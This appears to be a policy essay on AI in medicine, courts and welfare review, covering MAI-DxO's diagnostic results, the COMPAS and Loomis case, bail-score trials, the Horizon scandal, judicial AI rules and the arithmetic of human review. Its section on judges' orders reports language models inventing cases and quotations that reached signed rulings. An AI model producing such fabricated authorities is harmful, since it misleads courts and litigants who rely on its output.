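Microsoft published a comparison of AI with physicians in *Science* on 22 October 2026. Its system, MAI-DxO, has a language model play a panel of doctors with different jobs. *Sequential Diagnosis with Language Models* (Nori, Daswani and colleagues, 2025), an earlier version of the work, describes five of these doctors. One ranks the likely diseases, one picks tests, one argues against the leading theory, one watches the cost and one checks for consistency.

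The test resembles a consultation. The doctor or AI starts with two or three sentences about a patient and can then ask questions, order tests or commit to a diagnosis. A second language model holds the case file and reveals each finding only when asked for it. In the 2025 version, this model generated a plausible result if the file did not contain the test, so that missing results would not reveal which tests mattered. A third model compared the final diagnosis with the true one and counted it as correct if the patient's treatment would have been largely the same.

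The *Science* study used 304 difficult cases from *The New England Journal of Medicine* and 325 records of patients admitted through an emergency department. ICT&health's *AI outperforms doctors in simulated medical diagnosis* (2026) and EconoTimes' *Microsoft AI Diagnostic System Scores 83% on Complex Case Benchmark* (2026) give the results:

| Who made the diagnosis | Difficult journal cases | Emergency cases |
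|---|---|---|
| MAI-DxO | 83.2% | 80.3% |
| Generalist physicians | 36.1% with reference materials, 22% without | 46.8% |

The emergency cases matter more for public hospitals than the puzzles published in medical journals, which a generalist may never meet and would normally send to a specialist. A low score on those puzzles is not alarming, but a gap of more than 33 percentage points on ordinary admissions is harder to dismiss. Another study in *Science*, published in the spring, found a smaller gap. An OpenAI model was right or nearly right in 67% of emergency cases, compared with 55% for physicians, according to Semafor's *AI outperforms doctors in ER diagnoses* (2026).

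Microsoft compared its system with doctors working alone, without specialist colleagues. Every patient in the emergency set was ill enough for hospital admission, so the test gives little evidence of how often the AI would raise a false alarm over someone who could go home. The doctors also could not see or examine the patients. In a real department, a nurse may notice that a patient has turned grey before anyone records it. Microsoft plans a study with real patients at Beth Israel Deaconess Medical Center in Boston, which should show whether the system keeps its advantage.

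### When overriding the AI costs lives

On Microsoft's figures, a person's power to overrule the software can make decisions less safe, although many proposals for human control assume it can only make them safer. Out of 1,000 emergency patients like those in the test, the AI would diagnose 803 correctly and the doctors 468. If doctors always preferred their own conclusion, at least 335 patients would lose a correct diagnosis the AI had made. Most of them would survive the delay, but some would not. Doctors would do much better if they overruled the AI only with good reason, but how reliably people can tell when they have one is a separate problem of human review.

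A hospital that ignores a more accurate system also makes a life-or-death decision. A family could reasonably ask why nobody consulted the AI, just as they could ask why a doctor followed it blindly.

The usual reply is that accuracy on simulated cases does not settle priorities, consent or responsibility. This is clearly right about priorities. Even if the liver score predicted every death to the day, people would still have to decide whether a 30-year-old should come before a 65-year-old. The patient also still decides whether to consent, and may refuse an operation after a correct diagnosis because the likely extra months are not worth the pain. To make that choice, the patient needs to know how certain the diagnosis is and whether the doctor and the AI disagree about it.

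A hospital needs somebody who answers for the treatment, and the participants in Edinburgh wanted AI to support clinical judgement for similar reasons. But a doctor can take responsibility for following the AI as well as for overruling it. The need for an answerable person is therefore a poor reason to let doctors disregard the AI, though it is a reason to make them explain serious disagreements with it.

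The reply is also weaker for diagnosis than for priorities, because whether a patient has sepsis (a life-threatening reaction to infection) doesn't depend on anyone's values. For now, the better objection is that nobody has shown the same advantage on real wards. HealthDay's *Large language models perform poorly for differential diagnosis* (2026) also reports that models were good at naming the final diagnosis but worse at listing other possible diagnoses. That list is vital in an emergency, because doctors often have to treat the most dangerous possibility before they know the answer. epocrates' *Large language model tops physicians on complex diagnostic reasoning tasks* (2026) suggests using AI for second opinions until there are trials with patients, which fits the present evidence.

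### Checks that act in time

A second clinician is most useful when the doctor and the AI disagree about something that could kill the patient soon. Suppose a woman arrives with a fever. The doctor thinks she has flu and wants to send her home, but the AI suggests sepsis. Another doctor should examine her before she leaves, and preferably form an opinion before hearing what the first doctor or the AI concluded. If doubt remains, the hospital can keep her in, run a blood test and start antibiotics. If the AI suggests flu and the doctor suspects sepsis, the doctor should treat her without asking anyone's permission.

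Under this rule the AI can only add caution. This takes extra tests, beds and staff time, so a hospital should reserve the rule for dangerous conditions and count the false alarms. If nearly all the warnings are wrong, staff will start to ignore them.

Families can notice what both the doctor and the software miss. In England, Martha's Rule lets patients, relatives and staff request an urgent review by a separate critical care team at any time of day. It is named after Martha Mills, who died of sepsis in 2021, aged 13, after her parents had raised concerns. A coroner found that she would probably have survived if doctors had moved her to intensive care earlier. A family only needs to say that the patient is getting worse, without knowing whether the hospital used AI or proving that anyone made a mistake. A woman with a low VioGén risk rating, or her sister, should be able to ask for a new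 assessment just as easily.

Missing information should automatically trigger a further review. A woman who has just been beaten may not know whether her husband owns a gun, or may be too afraid to answer. If a form treats "don't know" as "no", her risk score falls. The software could instead withhold a low rating when important answers are missing, and pass the case to a specialist officer the same night. Until that officer has spoken to her, the police should protect her as if the risk were higher. VioGén already refers cases to forensic experts in a similar way, but in response to signs of danger rather than gaps in the form.

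The deadline for a fast review needs to be based on how quickly harm could come. A month is too long for a patient with acute-on-chronic liver failure, and two months would have been too long for Lobna Hemid. In the United States, transplant programmes can ask a national board of liver specialists to review a patient whose calculated score does not reflect their condition (UNOS, *Review of National Liver Review Board (NLRB) Diagnoses*). The UK has a route for exceptional patients who fall outside the usual criteria (NHS Blood and Transplant, 2025), but it concerns who may join the list, so it is of little use to a patient already on the list who ranks too low.

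Transplants are the hardest case because no option protects everyone while a decision is checked. The police can guard two women while they find out who is in more danger, but a hospital that gives a liver to one patient has to withhold it from another. A donated organ lasts only hours, so any challenge has to come before a liver becomes available. A hospital could go through the 21 facts with each patient when they join the list and again whenever their condition changes, and show them roughly where they rank and why.

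Even that would not catch a fault in the software. On 11 September 2019, an update to the kidney and pancreas schemes also introduced an untested change to the liver scheme. For eight days, until NHS Blood and Transplant removed it, the change affected how many patients appeared by name when the software matched a liver. A patient who missed an offer during that time would have had no way of knowing. Running the old and new versions on past donors before the launch and comparing the lists of names could have revealed the change.

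## Court decisions: risk scores, AI-drafted judgments and the right to a human judge

Someone who thinks a council, a hospital or the police made a wrong decision can often ask a court to review it. If the court makes a mistake, only a higher court can correct it, and the person may have to wait in prison.

AI can be used in court decisions in three ways. Software estimates the risk that a defendant will reoffend or miss a court date, and judges see the score when they decide on bail, a sentence or parole. Language models help judges research the law, summarise evidence and draft judgments. The third use, which senior judges now discuss as a serious possibility, is for software to decide some cases by itself, with a human judge available on appeal.

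### Eric Loomis and the secret formula

Prosecutors in Wisconsin charged Eric Loomis with five offences over a drive-by shooting. He denied taking part in the shooting and pleaded guilty to two lesser charges, fleeing a traffic officer and driving a vehicle without its owner's consent. Before sentencing, the court received a report with scores from COMPAS, a commercial tool that compares a defendant's criminal record and interview answers with those of other offenders. Loomis scored as high risk on all three of its scales. The judge ruled out probation, citing the scores, the seriousness of the crime and Loomis's record, and sentenced him to six years in prison and five under supervision.

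Loomis appealed. Northpointe, the maker of COMPAS, treated the formula as a trade secret, so Loomis could check the 21 answers about his record but not see how much each one counted. He also argued that the score described a group of people rather than him, and that it took his sex into account.

The Wisconsin Supreme Court's *State of Wisconsin v. Eric L. Loomis*, decided in July 2016, rejected all three arguments but restricted how judges may use a risk score. They may use it to help divert low-risk offenders from prison, to set the conditions of supervision, and to help assess whether someone can live safely in the community. They may not use it to decide whether a person goes to prison or for how long, and it must not be the deciding factor in whether supervision would be safe. The judge must also give other reasons that independently support the sentence.

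Any report containing COMPAS scores must list these limits and warn the judge that:

- Northpointe has relied on trade secrecy to withhold how the tool weighs its factors;
- the scores identify groups of high-risk offenders, not particular high-risk individuals;
- some studies have asked whether the scores rate a disproportionate number of minority offenders as high risk;
- the tool uses a national sample that nobody had yet checked against Wisconsin's population, and it needs constant monitoring;
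- its developers built it for decisions about treatment, supervision and parole, not for sentencing.

These warnings advise caution but give judges no way to tell how much to adjust a score. A judge who reads that the scores may overstate the risk posed by minority offenders cannot work out whether a Black defendant's score of 8 should be a 7 or a 5.

The limits did not help Loomis either. The sentencing judge had cited the score when ruling out probation, which comes close to using it to decide on prison. The Supreme Court let the sentence stand because the judge later explained it would have been exactly the same without COMPAS. No appeal court can test that statement, and a judge who has already seen a score may not know how much it mattered. In a separate opinion, the chief justice wrote that judges may "consider" a score but may not "rely" on it. The distinction is sensible, but applying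 it also depends on the judge's own account of how much the score mattered.

Justice Abrahamson wrote that she and the other judges on the court had not understood COMPAS. They had questioned both sides about how it worked, got few answers, and refused to accept a written submission from Northpointe. Abrahamson would have required every sentencing judge to discuss the tool's strengths, weaknesses and relevance on the record. That requirement is a better safeguard than a printed warning because it gives an appeal court some reasoning to examine.

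### Why two fair-sounding tests conflict

The warning about minority offenders refers to a dispute that had begun two months before the ruling. The news organisation ProPublica analysed COMPAS scores from Broward County, Florida, and found that among defendants who were not arrested again within two years, the tool had rated 44.9% of Black defendants as higher risk, compared with 23.5% of white defendants. Northpointe replied that Black and white defendants with the same score reoffended at similar rates.

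Both claims can be true of the same tool. Suppose a court scores 100 defendants from each of two groups, and that more people in group A will reoffend:

| | Group A | Group B |
|---|---|---|
| Will reoffend | 50 of 100 | 30 of 100 |
| Rated high risk | 75 of 100 | 25 of 100 |
| Reoffend, among those rated high risk | 45 of 75 (60%) | 15 of 25 (60%) |
| Reoffend, among those rated low risk | 5 of 25 (20%) | 15 of 75 (20%) |
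| Rated high risk, among those who will not reoffend | 30 of 50 (60%) | 10 of 70 (14%) |

A high-risk rating means a 60% chance of reoffending in both groups, which meets Northpointe's test. But people in group A who will not reoffend are more than four times as likely to be rated high-risk as their counterparts in group B, which is ProPublica's complaint.

This difference can arise without anyone programming it into the tool. Group A contains more people who will reoffend, so the tool rates more of its members as high risk. Because the tool's predictions are imperfect, that includes more people who will not reoffend. Researchers have since proved that when two groups reoffend at different rates, an imperfect score cannot in general satisfy both tests. A court could even out the false alarms by setting a higher threshold for rating members of group A as high risk, but it would then treat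 people with identical records differently because of their race.

Which test matters more depends on how the rating is used. If a high score leads to prison, false alarms take away harmless people's liberty and should be given more weight. If it leads to an offer of drug treatment, false alarms do much less damage.

The example also assumes that the court knows who reoffended. In practice the data record arrests, and arrest records have the same weakness as records of children's removals. Part of the difference between 50 and 30 may therefore come from closer policing of group A.

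### What judges did with the scores in Virginia

Virginia began giving judges risk scores for non-violent offenders in the early 2000s. If a defendant scored below a cutoff, the state's guidelines recommended an alternative to jail or prison. This was meant to reduce imprisonment without increasing crime. Stevenson and Doleac (2024), in *Algorithmic Risk Assessment in the Hands of Humans*, found no detectable fall in imprisonment or improvement in public safety.

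The scores influenced judges' sentences. In a 2019 working paper of the same title, Stevenson and Doleac compared defendants just below the cutoff with otherwise similar defendants just above it. Those just below were 6 percentage points less likely to go to jail or prison, and their sentences were about 23% shorter. But judges diverted fewer than half of the people the guidelines recommended for diversion. Across the state, low-scoring defendants spent less time behind bars and high-scoring defendants spent more, while the total stayed about the same. Judges also seemed to use the scores less over time.

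Age explains part of the disappointing result. Young adults reoffend more often, so the tool gave them higher scores, but judges have long been more lenient with young people, whom they consider less to blame. Use of the scores raised young defendants' chance of imprisonment by 4 percentage points relative to older defendants. If judges had followed every recommendation, the rise would have been about 15 points. A judge who does not imprison a 20-year-old with a high score may have predicted the risk correctly but also considered other factors.

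Stevenson and Doleac found no effect of the risk scores on racial disparities statewide, though their data could not rule out a moderate one. Disparities grew in the courts where the scores had most influence, partly because judges used their discretion more leniently for high-scoring white defendants than for Black defendants with the same scores. In Pittsburgh, call screeners' discretion produced a smaller racial gap than the child protection tool would have produced alone. Human judgement can reduce a score's unfairness or add to it, so its effect has to be measured in each place.

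### Two randomised trials of bail scores

Virginia introduced its tool statewide, so researchers had to rely on comparisons between defendants. In Dane County, Wisconsin, the court officials who hold first hearings saw results from a tool called the Public Safety Assessment in a random half of cases from mid-2017 to the end of 2019. The tool uses a defendant's age, current charge and criminal history to score the risk of a new crime, a new violent crime or a missed court date, and recommends whether to require cash bail. The alternative in Dane County is a signature bond, which lets the person go without paying anything.

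The scores changed officials' decisions but did not significantly change the outcomes that followed. Among people who scored 5 out of 6 for risk of new crime, 45% got a signature bond when the official could see the score, compared with 58% when the official could not. Danser, Greiner and colleagues (2024), in *Randomized Control Trial Evaluation of the Implementation of the PSA-DMF*, found new criminal activity in 28% of cases with the tool and 27% without it, a difference that chance could easily explain. Missed court dates, days in jail and measures of racial fairness did not change significantly either.

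Danser and colleagues suggest two reasons: the scores separated high-risk from low-risk people poorly in Dane County, and bail itself made little difference. They estimate that only about 5% of those arrested would misbehave after a signature bond but not after low cash bail. For everyone else, even a perfect prediction would not have helped the court prevent misconduct.

In *Does AI help humans make better decisions?*, Ben-Michael, Greiner and colleagues (2024) analysed 1,891 first arrests from the trial to test whether the tool would have done better without the human. Officials' decisions differed from its recommendation in slightly more than 30% of cases when they had not seen it, and about 5.6 percentage points less often when they had. Seeing it did not make their decisions more accurate. Following the tool automatically would have imposed bail on more people who would have caused no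 trouble if released, especially among non-white defendants.

Ben-Michael and colleagues also gave the defendants' details to Llama 3, a language model, and asked it to choose between release and bail. It too was harsher than the officials and no better at identifying the people who would offend. This is weak evidence about today's models, which are far more capable. Llama 3 was also given only the tool's inputs, whereas an official at a hearing sees and hears much more.

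In a sister trial in Utah, judges who overruled the tool usually did so to require cash bail, whereas officials in Wisconsin usually did so to release someone. A right to a human decision therefore does not guarantee a more lenient one. The Utah judges made the first decision from paper files, without hearing from the defendant or any lawyer. *Triage Score* (Imai, Shin and colleagues, 2026) reports figures for 9,855 cases which imply that judges set cash bail for about 80% of the people the tool would have released when they did not see the tool, and about 72% when they did.

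Imai and colleagues draw the broader lesson that such tools should predict the effects of a judge's decision. A risk score estimates what a defendant will do if released, but a judge needs to know whether bail would change that and what burdens it would impose. Two defendants can have the same score even if bail would stop only one of them from offending, and the case for setting bail is much stronger for that defendant.

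Judges departed from the recommendations so often that, by any reasonable measure, all these decisions were made mainly by humans. A right that applies only when software decides alone would not have helped any defendant in Virginia, Wisconsin or Utah.

### Invented law in judges' orders

A judge who receives a risk score still has to write the reasons for the decision. A language model can draft them, but it can also cite cases that do not exist or invent quotations from judgments.

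In July 2025 two US federal judges withdrew rulings that contained such errors. Judge Julien Neals, in New Jersey, had let investors continue a lawsuit against the drug company CorMedix. A lawyer for the company pointed out that the opinion attributed invented quotations to real cases and misstated the outcomes of other cases. Neals withdrew the opinion the next day. In Mississippi, Judge Henry Wingate had temporarily blocked a state law against diversity programmes in public education. His order named people who were not parties to the case and quoted words that were not in the law. Wingate replaced the order after the state's lawyers asked about the errors. At first he called them clerical and declined to explain further.

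In October, Senator Chuck Grassley published letters from both judges explaining what had happened. An intern in Neals's office had used ChatGPT, and a law clerk in Wingate's had used Perplexity, an AI search tool. Each office had released a draft before the usual checks.

Invented cases can also reach a judge through a lawyer. In the United States, judges often sign orders that one side has drafted. A trial judge in a Georgia divorce case signed an order, apparently prepared by the husband's lawyer, that relied on two nonexistent cases. The wife appealed, and in June 2025 the Georgia Court of Appeals set the order aside, sent the case back and fined the lawyer $2,500. The court suspected that AI had been used but could not confirm it.

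In all three cases the losing side noticed the mistake. An invented authority is the easiest AI error to find, because anybody with access to a legal database can look it up, but a litigant without a lawyer may not know how. Courts should check citations themselves rather than leave this to the parties. Somebody other than the drafter can open every cited case before the judge signs the order. If an error still gets through, the court should keep the faulty version on the public record and explain what it changed, because otherwise nobody can count how often this happens.

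A summary that leaves out evidence is harder to catch, but a party to a court case is better placed to notice the gap than most people affected by such a summary. They know what evidence they gave, and the judge has to publish reasons. If the reasons leave out a witness's evidence, the party can say so on appeal. Mrs Harker's refusal letter would give her much less to compare with her file.

Some judges have disclosed their use of AI. In 2025 Christopher McNall, a UK tax tribunal judge, said in a written decision that he had used AI to summarise the papers in a procedural dispute and had checked the summaries. The guidance for judges in England and Wales did not require this disclosure.

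### The presumption that computers work

Judges also have to decide how far to trust software that one side relies on as evidence. English criminal courts presume that a computer was working properly unless there is evidence that it was not. Until 2000, section 69 of the Police and Criminal Evidence Act 1984 instead required whoever relied on a computer record to show that the computer had been operating properly. The Law Commission, which advises on law reform, recommended repeal because the rule was often impractical, and Parliament agreed in 1999.

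In the same period, the Post Office installed Horizon, an accounting system built by Fujitsu, in its branches. When Horizon showed a shortfall at a branch, the Post Office often accused the person who ran it. British courts convicted more than 900 people of theft, fraud or false accounting in cases that involved Horizon data. Seema Misra, who ran a branch in Surrey, went to prison in 2010 while pregnant, although her defence had argued at trial that Horizon was at fault.

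A defendant could rebut the presumption with evidence of a fault, but the Post Office and Fujitsu held the records containing that evidence, so a branch manager could hardly prove a bug. Loomis faced a similar problem with COMPAS, although he could at least see the answers used to calculate his score.

The presumption was only one cause of the convictions. When the Court of Appeal quashed 39 of them in April 2021, including Misra's, it found that the Post Office had failed to properly investigate Horizon's problems or disclose them. Honest disclosure might have exposed the bugs even under the present rule. But the presumption meant that the Post Office could usually bring a case without proving that Horizon was reliable, so it had less reason to look for faults. In May 2024 Parliament quashed most of the remaining convictions by statute. *AI in our Justice System* (Adams Bhatti, 2025), a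 report for the legal charity JUSTICE, proposes that everyone who builds or uses AI in the justice system should have a duty to pause or stop if it seriously threatens human rights or the rule of law. A similar duty would have applied to Horizon long before the High Court found in 2019 that bugs could cause false shortfalls.

The presumption that a machine was in working order suits AI even less well than it suited Horizon. A language model that invents a legal case, or a face recognition system that identifies the wrong person, may be working exactly as designed. A court needs to know how often the system is wrong in cases like the one before it.

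Between January and April 2025, the Ministry of Justice asked for evidence on reforming the presumption. It suggested separating evidence that software generates, such as Horizon's shortfalls, from ordinary digital material such as text messages and photographs. This distinction is sensible because bringing back section 69 for every phone record would slow down thousands of cases in which nobody doubts the computer. For software that generates the disputed fact, the law could require the side relying on it to disclose its known faults, error rate and relevant test results. The presumption still applies until Parliament or a higher court replaces it.

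### A machine first and a judge on appeal

The Master of the Rolls accepted in a speech that some people may prefer a machine to decide on child custody (Vos, 2025). In the same speech, he said he thinks it safe to assume that machine-made decisions will, before very long, be at least as reliable as human ones in many areas. Someone claiming compensation for an injury might prefer an AI's figure now to waiting two years for a similar figure from a judge, especially if they could appeal to a human.

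Vos does not conclude that machines should replace judges. A person can challenge a government department's decision in court, but there is no further appeal from the final court. Article 6 of the European Convention on Human Rights guarantees a hearing by an "independent and impartial tribunal", and Vos currently thinks an AI is probably not one, although he sees both sides. Its answers depend on its training, and it cannot feel sympathy or show mercy. He also mentions experiments in which machines gave equally convincing reasons for opposite results. If that remains true, a well-written judgment from a machine will be poor evidence that the result is right.

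The main objection to putting the human judge at the appeal stage is that it creates two tiers of justice. People with money, lawyers and patience would get a human judge, and everyone else would have to accept the software's decision. Suppose software assesses compensation in 1,000 injury claims and gets 50 wrong, half too high and half too low. Insurers employ lawyers and appeal 20 of the 25 awards that are too high. Injured people, who are often tired and short of money, appeal only five of the 25 that are too low. If every appeal succeeds, 25 errors remain, and 20 of them leave an injured person with too little, so the outcomes favour insurers even though the software favoured neither side.

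The appeal might also be narrower than it sounds. Vos points out that appeal courts do not overturn a decision simply because they would have seen the facts differently. If that rule applied to software's findings, the human judge could have to accept its account of the facts.

Supporters can fairly reply that justice already has tiers. Many people cannot afford a lawyer or wait two years, so they settle for less than their claim is worth or never bring it. If human judges would have got 100 of the 1,000 awards wrong, injured people might do better with the software even after the lopsided appeals. The objection is therefore strongest against a system that forces people to start with the machine and makes appeals expensive. It is much weaker if claimants can choose a judge at the start without a long delay, and if appeals are free and re-examine the facts.

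These conditions could work for a small money claim. They would not be enough for prison or the removal of a child, because the person would lose their liberty or their family while waiting for the human hearing. Those decisions also involve coercive power, which is another reason to leave them to a human.

Vos also worries that, even if the law requires human judges, courts will be under pressure to let them simply endorse the AI's advice, because checking it in every case will be slow and expensive. AI could then effectively decide a litigant's case at every stage, even though a human judge formally made each decision.

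### Victoria's ban and the rules that followed

In Australia, the Victorian Law Reform Commission's *Recommendations*, part of a report that reached the state parliament in February 2026, include a ban on using AI for judicial decision-making. The ban is not meant to cover "supportive uses". The Commission also recommends that courts publish a list of their AI tools, notify people whose rights are significantly affected by a decision that AI made or materially influenced, and ensure human oversight of such decisions.

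The notice requirement is the most useful of these for anyone considering an appeal, because "materially influenced" covers AI-assisted decisions as well as solely automated ones. Article 22 of the GDPR covers only solely automated decisions.

Everyone the Victorian Law Reform Commission consulted on the ban supported it. The Commission's *Judicial officer guidelines to support the safe use of AI* lists reasons for the ban, including automation bias, the loss of judges' own skills, and the influence that private suppliers might gain over courts. Software that repeats patterns in old judgments could also stop the law from developing. The Commission cites a UN expert on judicial independence who holds that the right to a fair tribunal requires access to a human judge. This view doesn't settle whether access on appeal would be enough.

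The Commission admits that the line between supporting a decision and making it is hard to draw. It would allow AI to produce chronologies and summaries, but would not let judges use AI to predict outcomes or comment on their drafts. It says courts might in future consider AI for small, simple civil disputes, with extreme caution, if the problems of inaccuracy, bias and opacity are reduced enough.

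The Supreme Court of Victoria issued guidelines for its judges on 14 May 2026. Judges must not use generative AI for judicial decision-making, but they may use AI to find material in a case, produce summaries and chronologies, help with legal research and proofread. These uses do not replace reading or hearing the evidence, and judges may use only court-approved tools for work on cases.

The court's ban is narrower than the one the Commission recommended, because it names only generative AI. A risk score like the one in Loomis's file comes from a statistical formula that generates no text, so the ban does not clearly cover it. The guidelines say that judges exercise their own judgement, but Wisconsin's judges also believed they were doing so when they used risk scores.

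New South Wales is stricter than Victoria. Its judges may not use generative AI to analyse evidence for a judgment, or even to proofread one. That rule is clearer, but it also rules out uses that probably carry little risk, such as correcting spelling. Victoria relies more on judges to read the evidence behind an AI summary, which busy officials in other services have often struggled to do.

Victoria also sets stricter AI rules for people who appear in court than for its judges. A separate Supreme Court practice note requires lawyers, litigants and witnesses to verify AI-generated content and forbids them to use one AI tool to check another, according to Hall & Wilcox's *Supreme Court of Victoria issues AI guidelines for court users and judicial officers* (2026). The court can consider a breach when it awards costs. The judges' guidelines contain no matching rule on verification and no penalty.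 Hall & Wilcox's *County Court of Victoria issues guidance on the use of AI* (2026) reports that the state's County Court has since issued its own practice note and judicial guidelines.

The Supreme Court's guidelines also do not require a judge to tell the parties about an AI summary. The court had told the Commission that it opposed disclosure of supportive uses of AI, because a judge's reasons stand on their own and an appeal can correct any error in them. This argument is fair when the reasons misstate the law or overlook a witness, but weaker when a summary has made a witness seem less believable than the transcript does, because the reasons may then record only that the judge did not believe the witness.

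## What a human reviewer adds, and when review fails

A person who checks an AI's output can correct its mistakes but also overturn results that were right. Whether the check improves decisions depends on how often each happens, and public bodies rarely publish either figure.

### The arithmetic of review

Suppose that a share p of the AI's outputs is wrong. The reviewer corrects a share c of the wrong outputs and wrongly overturns a share f of the right ones. The share of final decisions that are wrong is then:

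p(1 − c) + (1 − p)f

The first part counts the errors the reviewer missed, and the second counts those the reviewer introduced.

If software decides 1,000 benefit claims and gets 10% wrong (p), it makes 100 errors. A reviewer who corrects 30% of those errors (c) leaves 70. If the reviewer also wrongly overturns 2% of the 900 correct decisions (f), that adds 18 errors. The total is then 88 wrong decisions, or 8.8%, so reviewing all 1,000 claims prevents a net 12 errors.

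Review makes results worse when the reviewer introduces more errors than they correct, which happens when (1 − p)f is greater than pc. In this example, that happens when f, the share of correct outputs the reviewer wrongly overturns, is above 3.3%. If f were 5%, the department would get 11.5% of its final decisions wrong, more than it would without review.

The result also depends on how good the software is. The same reviewer, with c at 30% and f at 2%, has these effects on different tools:

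| Wrong before review | Wrong after review |
|---|---|
| 30% | 22.4% |
| 10% | 8.8% |
| 5% | 5.4% |
| 2% | 3.4% |

This reviewer helps only if the software is wrong more than 6.25% of the time. If a department buys more accurate software without changing its review process, a review that used to help could become harmful.

Reviewers may also get worse at finding errors as errors become rarer. In *Rare items often missed in visual searches* (2005), Wolfe, Horowitz and Kenner asked people to look for tools in cluttered pictures. Participants missed 7% of the tools when half the pictures contained one, but 30% when only one picture in a hundred did. Reading a benefit file is a different task, but an official who has seen 200 sound recommendations in a row has a similar reason to stop looking closely.

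A second reviewer does not necessarily help. Suppose another official, as likely as the first to overturn a right decision, checks all 1,000 claims but reads the same summaries and catches none of the remaining errors. The share of wrong decisions rises from 8.8% to 10.6%, which is higher than with the software alone. In Mrs Harker's case, where the neurologist's letter was missing, c is zero for every reviewer who reads only the summary.

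The formula counts every error equally, although some errors do much more harm than others. A council might accept 40 unnecessary visits to find 30 neglected children, even though total errors rise. It should then count missed children and unnecessary visits separately, with a c and an f for each. The formula also assumes that each case has a right answer, so it is of little use in disputes about values.

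### Automation bias and selective adherence

Automation bias lowers c. An official may follow bad advice, such as a recommendation to refuse a valid claim, or fail to act because the software gave no warning. Algorithm aversion raises f, because it leads people to reject a machine's advice even when they know it is more accurate than human judgement. De-Arteaga and colleagues cite earlier research in which complex tasks and time pressure increased over-reliance, while being accountable to others for a decision reduced it.

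Two public administration researchers tested for automation bias in the Netherlands. They gave 605 people a prediction about teachers' performance, together with other evidence that contradicted it. Some read that the prediction came from an algorithm, and others that it came from a human expert. People were no more likely to follow the algorithm than the expert, and the result was the same in a second experiment with 904 people.

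The experiments do not show that people are good at spotting a machine's mistakes. They tested whether people trust a machine more than an expert who gives the same advice, and someone who defers to both will miss mistakes by either. The results do suggest that replacing a human adviser with software need not make officials more deferential.

The second experiment also varied the teachers' ethnic background. Participants were more likely to follow a prediction of poor performance when the teacher belonged to a negatively stereotyped minority, whether the prediction came from an algorithm or a person. The researchers call this bias selective adherence, which means following advice more readily when it fits a stereotype.

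Selective adherence can make decisions unfair even if the software is equally accurate for everyone. Suppose the software wrongly refuses 100 claimants from a majority group and 100 from a minority. If officials correct 45 of the majority's wrongful refusals and 15 of the minority's, the overall correction rate is still 30%, but 85 minority claimants remain wrongly refused, compared with 55 from the majority. An audit of the software alone would miss this disparity because it comes from the officials' corrections.

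A third experiment, with 1,345 civil servants, again found no automation bias, and this time no selective adherence. It took place soon after the childcare benefits scandal, and the researchers suggest that the scandal had made officials more alert to discrimination. That is plausible, but the experiment did not test it. If they are right, officials may become less alert as memories of the scandal fade.

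These experiments used a simple prediction, but language models also give reasons, which can make a wrong answer more convincing. In *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* (2025), Qazi, Ali and colleagues ran a randomised trial with 44 doctors in Pakistan who had each completed 20 hours of training in using AI. Each doctor worked through six written cases and could consult advice from ChatGPT-4o. For half the doctors, the researchers planted errors in the advice on three cases.

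Doctors given sound advice scored about 85% for diagnostic reasoning, and those given flawed advice scored about 73%. After statistical adjustment, the gap was 14 percentage points. The flawed advice contained errors in only half the cases, so the drop in scores on those cases was probably larger than the overall gap.

The trial was small, and models have improved a great deal since. All the doctors had the training and the AI advice, so the trial can't show whether the training helps or whether they would have done better without the advice. But it shows that trained professionals can miss a language model's errors in their own field, and an official reading medical evidence for a benefit claim usually knows much less medicine than these doctors.

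### Avola and the cost of disagreeing

Some officials notice an error but let it through because they do not have time to disagree. The Dutch welfare tool Avola shows how this could happen.

Avola advises caseworkers on whether someone qualifies for social assistance. It applies written rules, drawn from the law, to the applicant's circumstances. Its report gives the advice, how it applied the rules, and the facts that decided the result. Rotterdam has used it since June 2022 (Dutch Algorithm Register, *Rights of Rotterdam residents*) and the Leiden region since August 2025 (Dutch Algorithm Register, *Assess assistance application*). In both places the caseworker decides and may depart from the advice.

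The report gives a caseworker much more to check than a risk score does. If Avola has counted a partner who moved out in March, the caseworker can see and correct the error. But both register entries state that the advice can be wrong only if the information is incorrect. A caseworker who believes this will check the facts but not the rules. The rules also need checking, because turning a law into software involves interpreting it. For example, a yes-or-no question about whether a claimant shares a household may not fit someone whose friend sleeps on her sofa.

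*Co-constructing sociotechnical AI governance* (de Troya, Enbergs and colleagues, 2026) examines how the caseworker's check could fail in an unnamed Dutch city that also uses Avola. It uses an engineering method for tracing how accidents happen in complex systems. In one scenario, a government database holds out-of-date information about an applicant, so Avola applies the rules correctly to the wrong facts. The caseworker trusts the result because the software "implements the law", and refuses someone who qualifies.

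The researchers also suggest that caseworkers may feel pressed for time and may have to justify any departure from Avola's advice in a report that quality assurance staff check. The study had eight participants: four from the city administration, two from an ombudsman's office and two from civil society organisations. None was a caseworker, so the study identifies a possible risk but does not show how often it occurs.

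If agreeing takes one click and disagreeing takes a half-hour report, a caseworker with a full queue will accept the advice in doubtful cases. This reduces wrong departures from the advice as well as right ones. If it halves both c and f in the first example, to 15% and 1%, the final error rate rises from 8.8% to 9.4% and the review loses half its benefit. Managers might not notice, because caseworkers would depart from the advice half as often and their decisions would look more consistent.

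Requiring officials to give reasons when they disagree with a tool makes them answer for their choices, and it may deter careless overrides of an accurate tool. The problem is that they don't have to explain decisions to agree with it. An agency could instead ask for brief reasons in every case, or for fuller reasons in a random sample that includes decisions to agree.

The evidence of pressure is firmer in other services. The county that includes Pittsburgh required a written justification for overriding its child protection tool (Green, 2021). Most of the asylum decision-makers who answered the UK borders inspector's survey thought managers put quantity first.

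In the Dutch city, nobody could tell whether the caseworkers' review helped or harmed, because nobody tracked the tool's errors. In the city's human rights impact assessment, the answer to a question about error measures was that errors happen but are "so marginal that no number can be attached to it". Complaints might have revealed a pattern of errors, but the city passes each one to the caseworker responsible for the case, who may have missed the error.

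### Green's case against human oversight rules

Green examined 41 policies from around the world that require human oversight of government algorithms. In *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms*, he argues that the evidence suggests people cannot do what these policies require, such as judging when an algorithm is wrong. As a result, he argues, the policies make it acceptable to use tools that are not good enough.

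The argument is roughly that an agency wants to use a tool too inaccurate or controversial to decide cases alone, and a policy allows it as long as an official has the final say. The official then misses most of the errors, so people suffer much the same harm as if the tool had decided. But the agency can now cite the human check as proof of safety, and both it and the supplier can blame the official when something goes wrong.

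Green proposes that before adopting a tool, an agency must show that an algorithm is appropriate for the decision and that evidence supports any human oversight it plans to rely on. The public would then review this justification through a democratic process, and the agency could not use the tool without approval.

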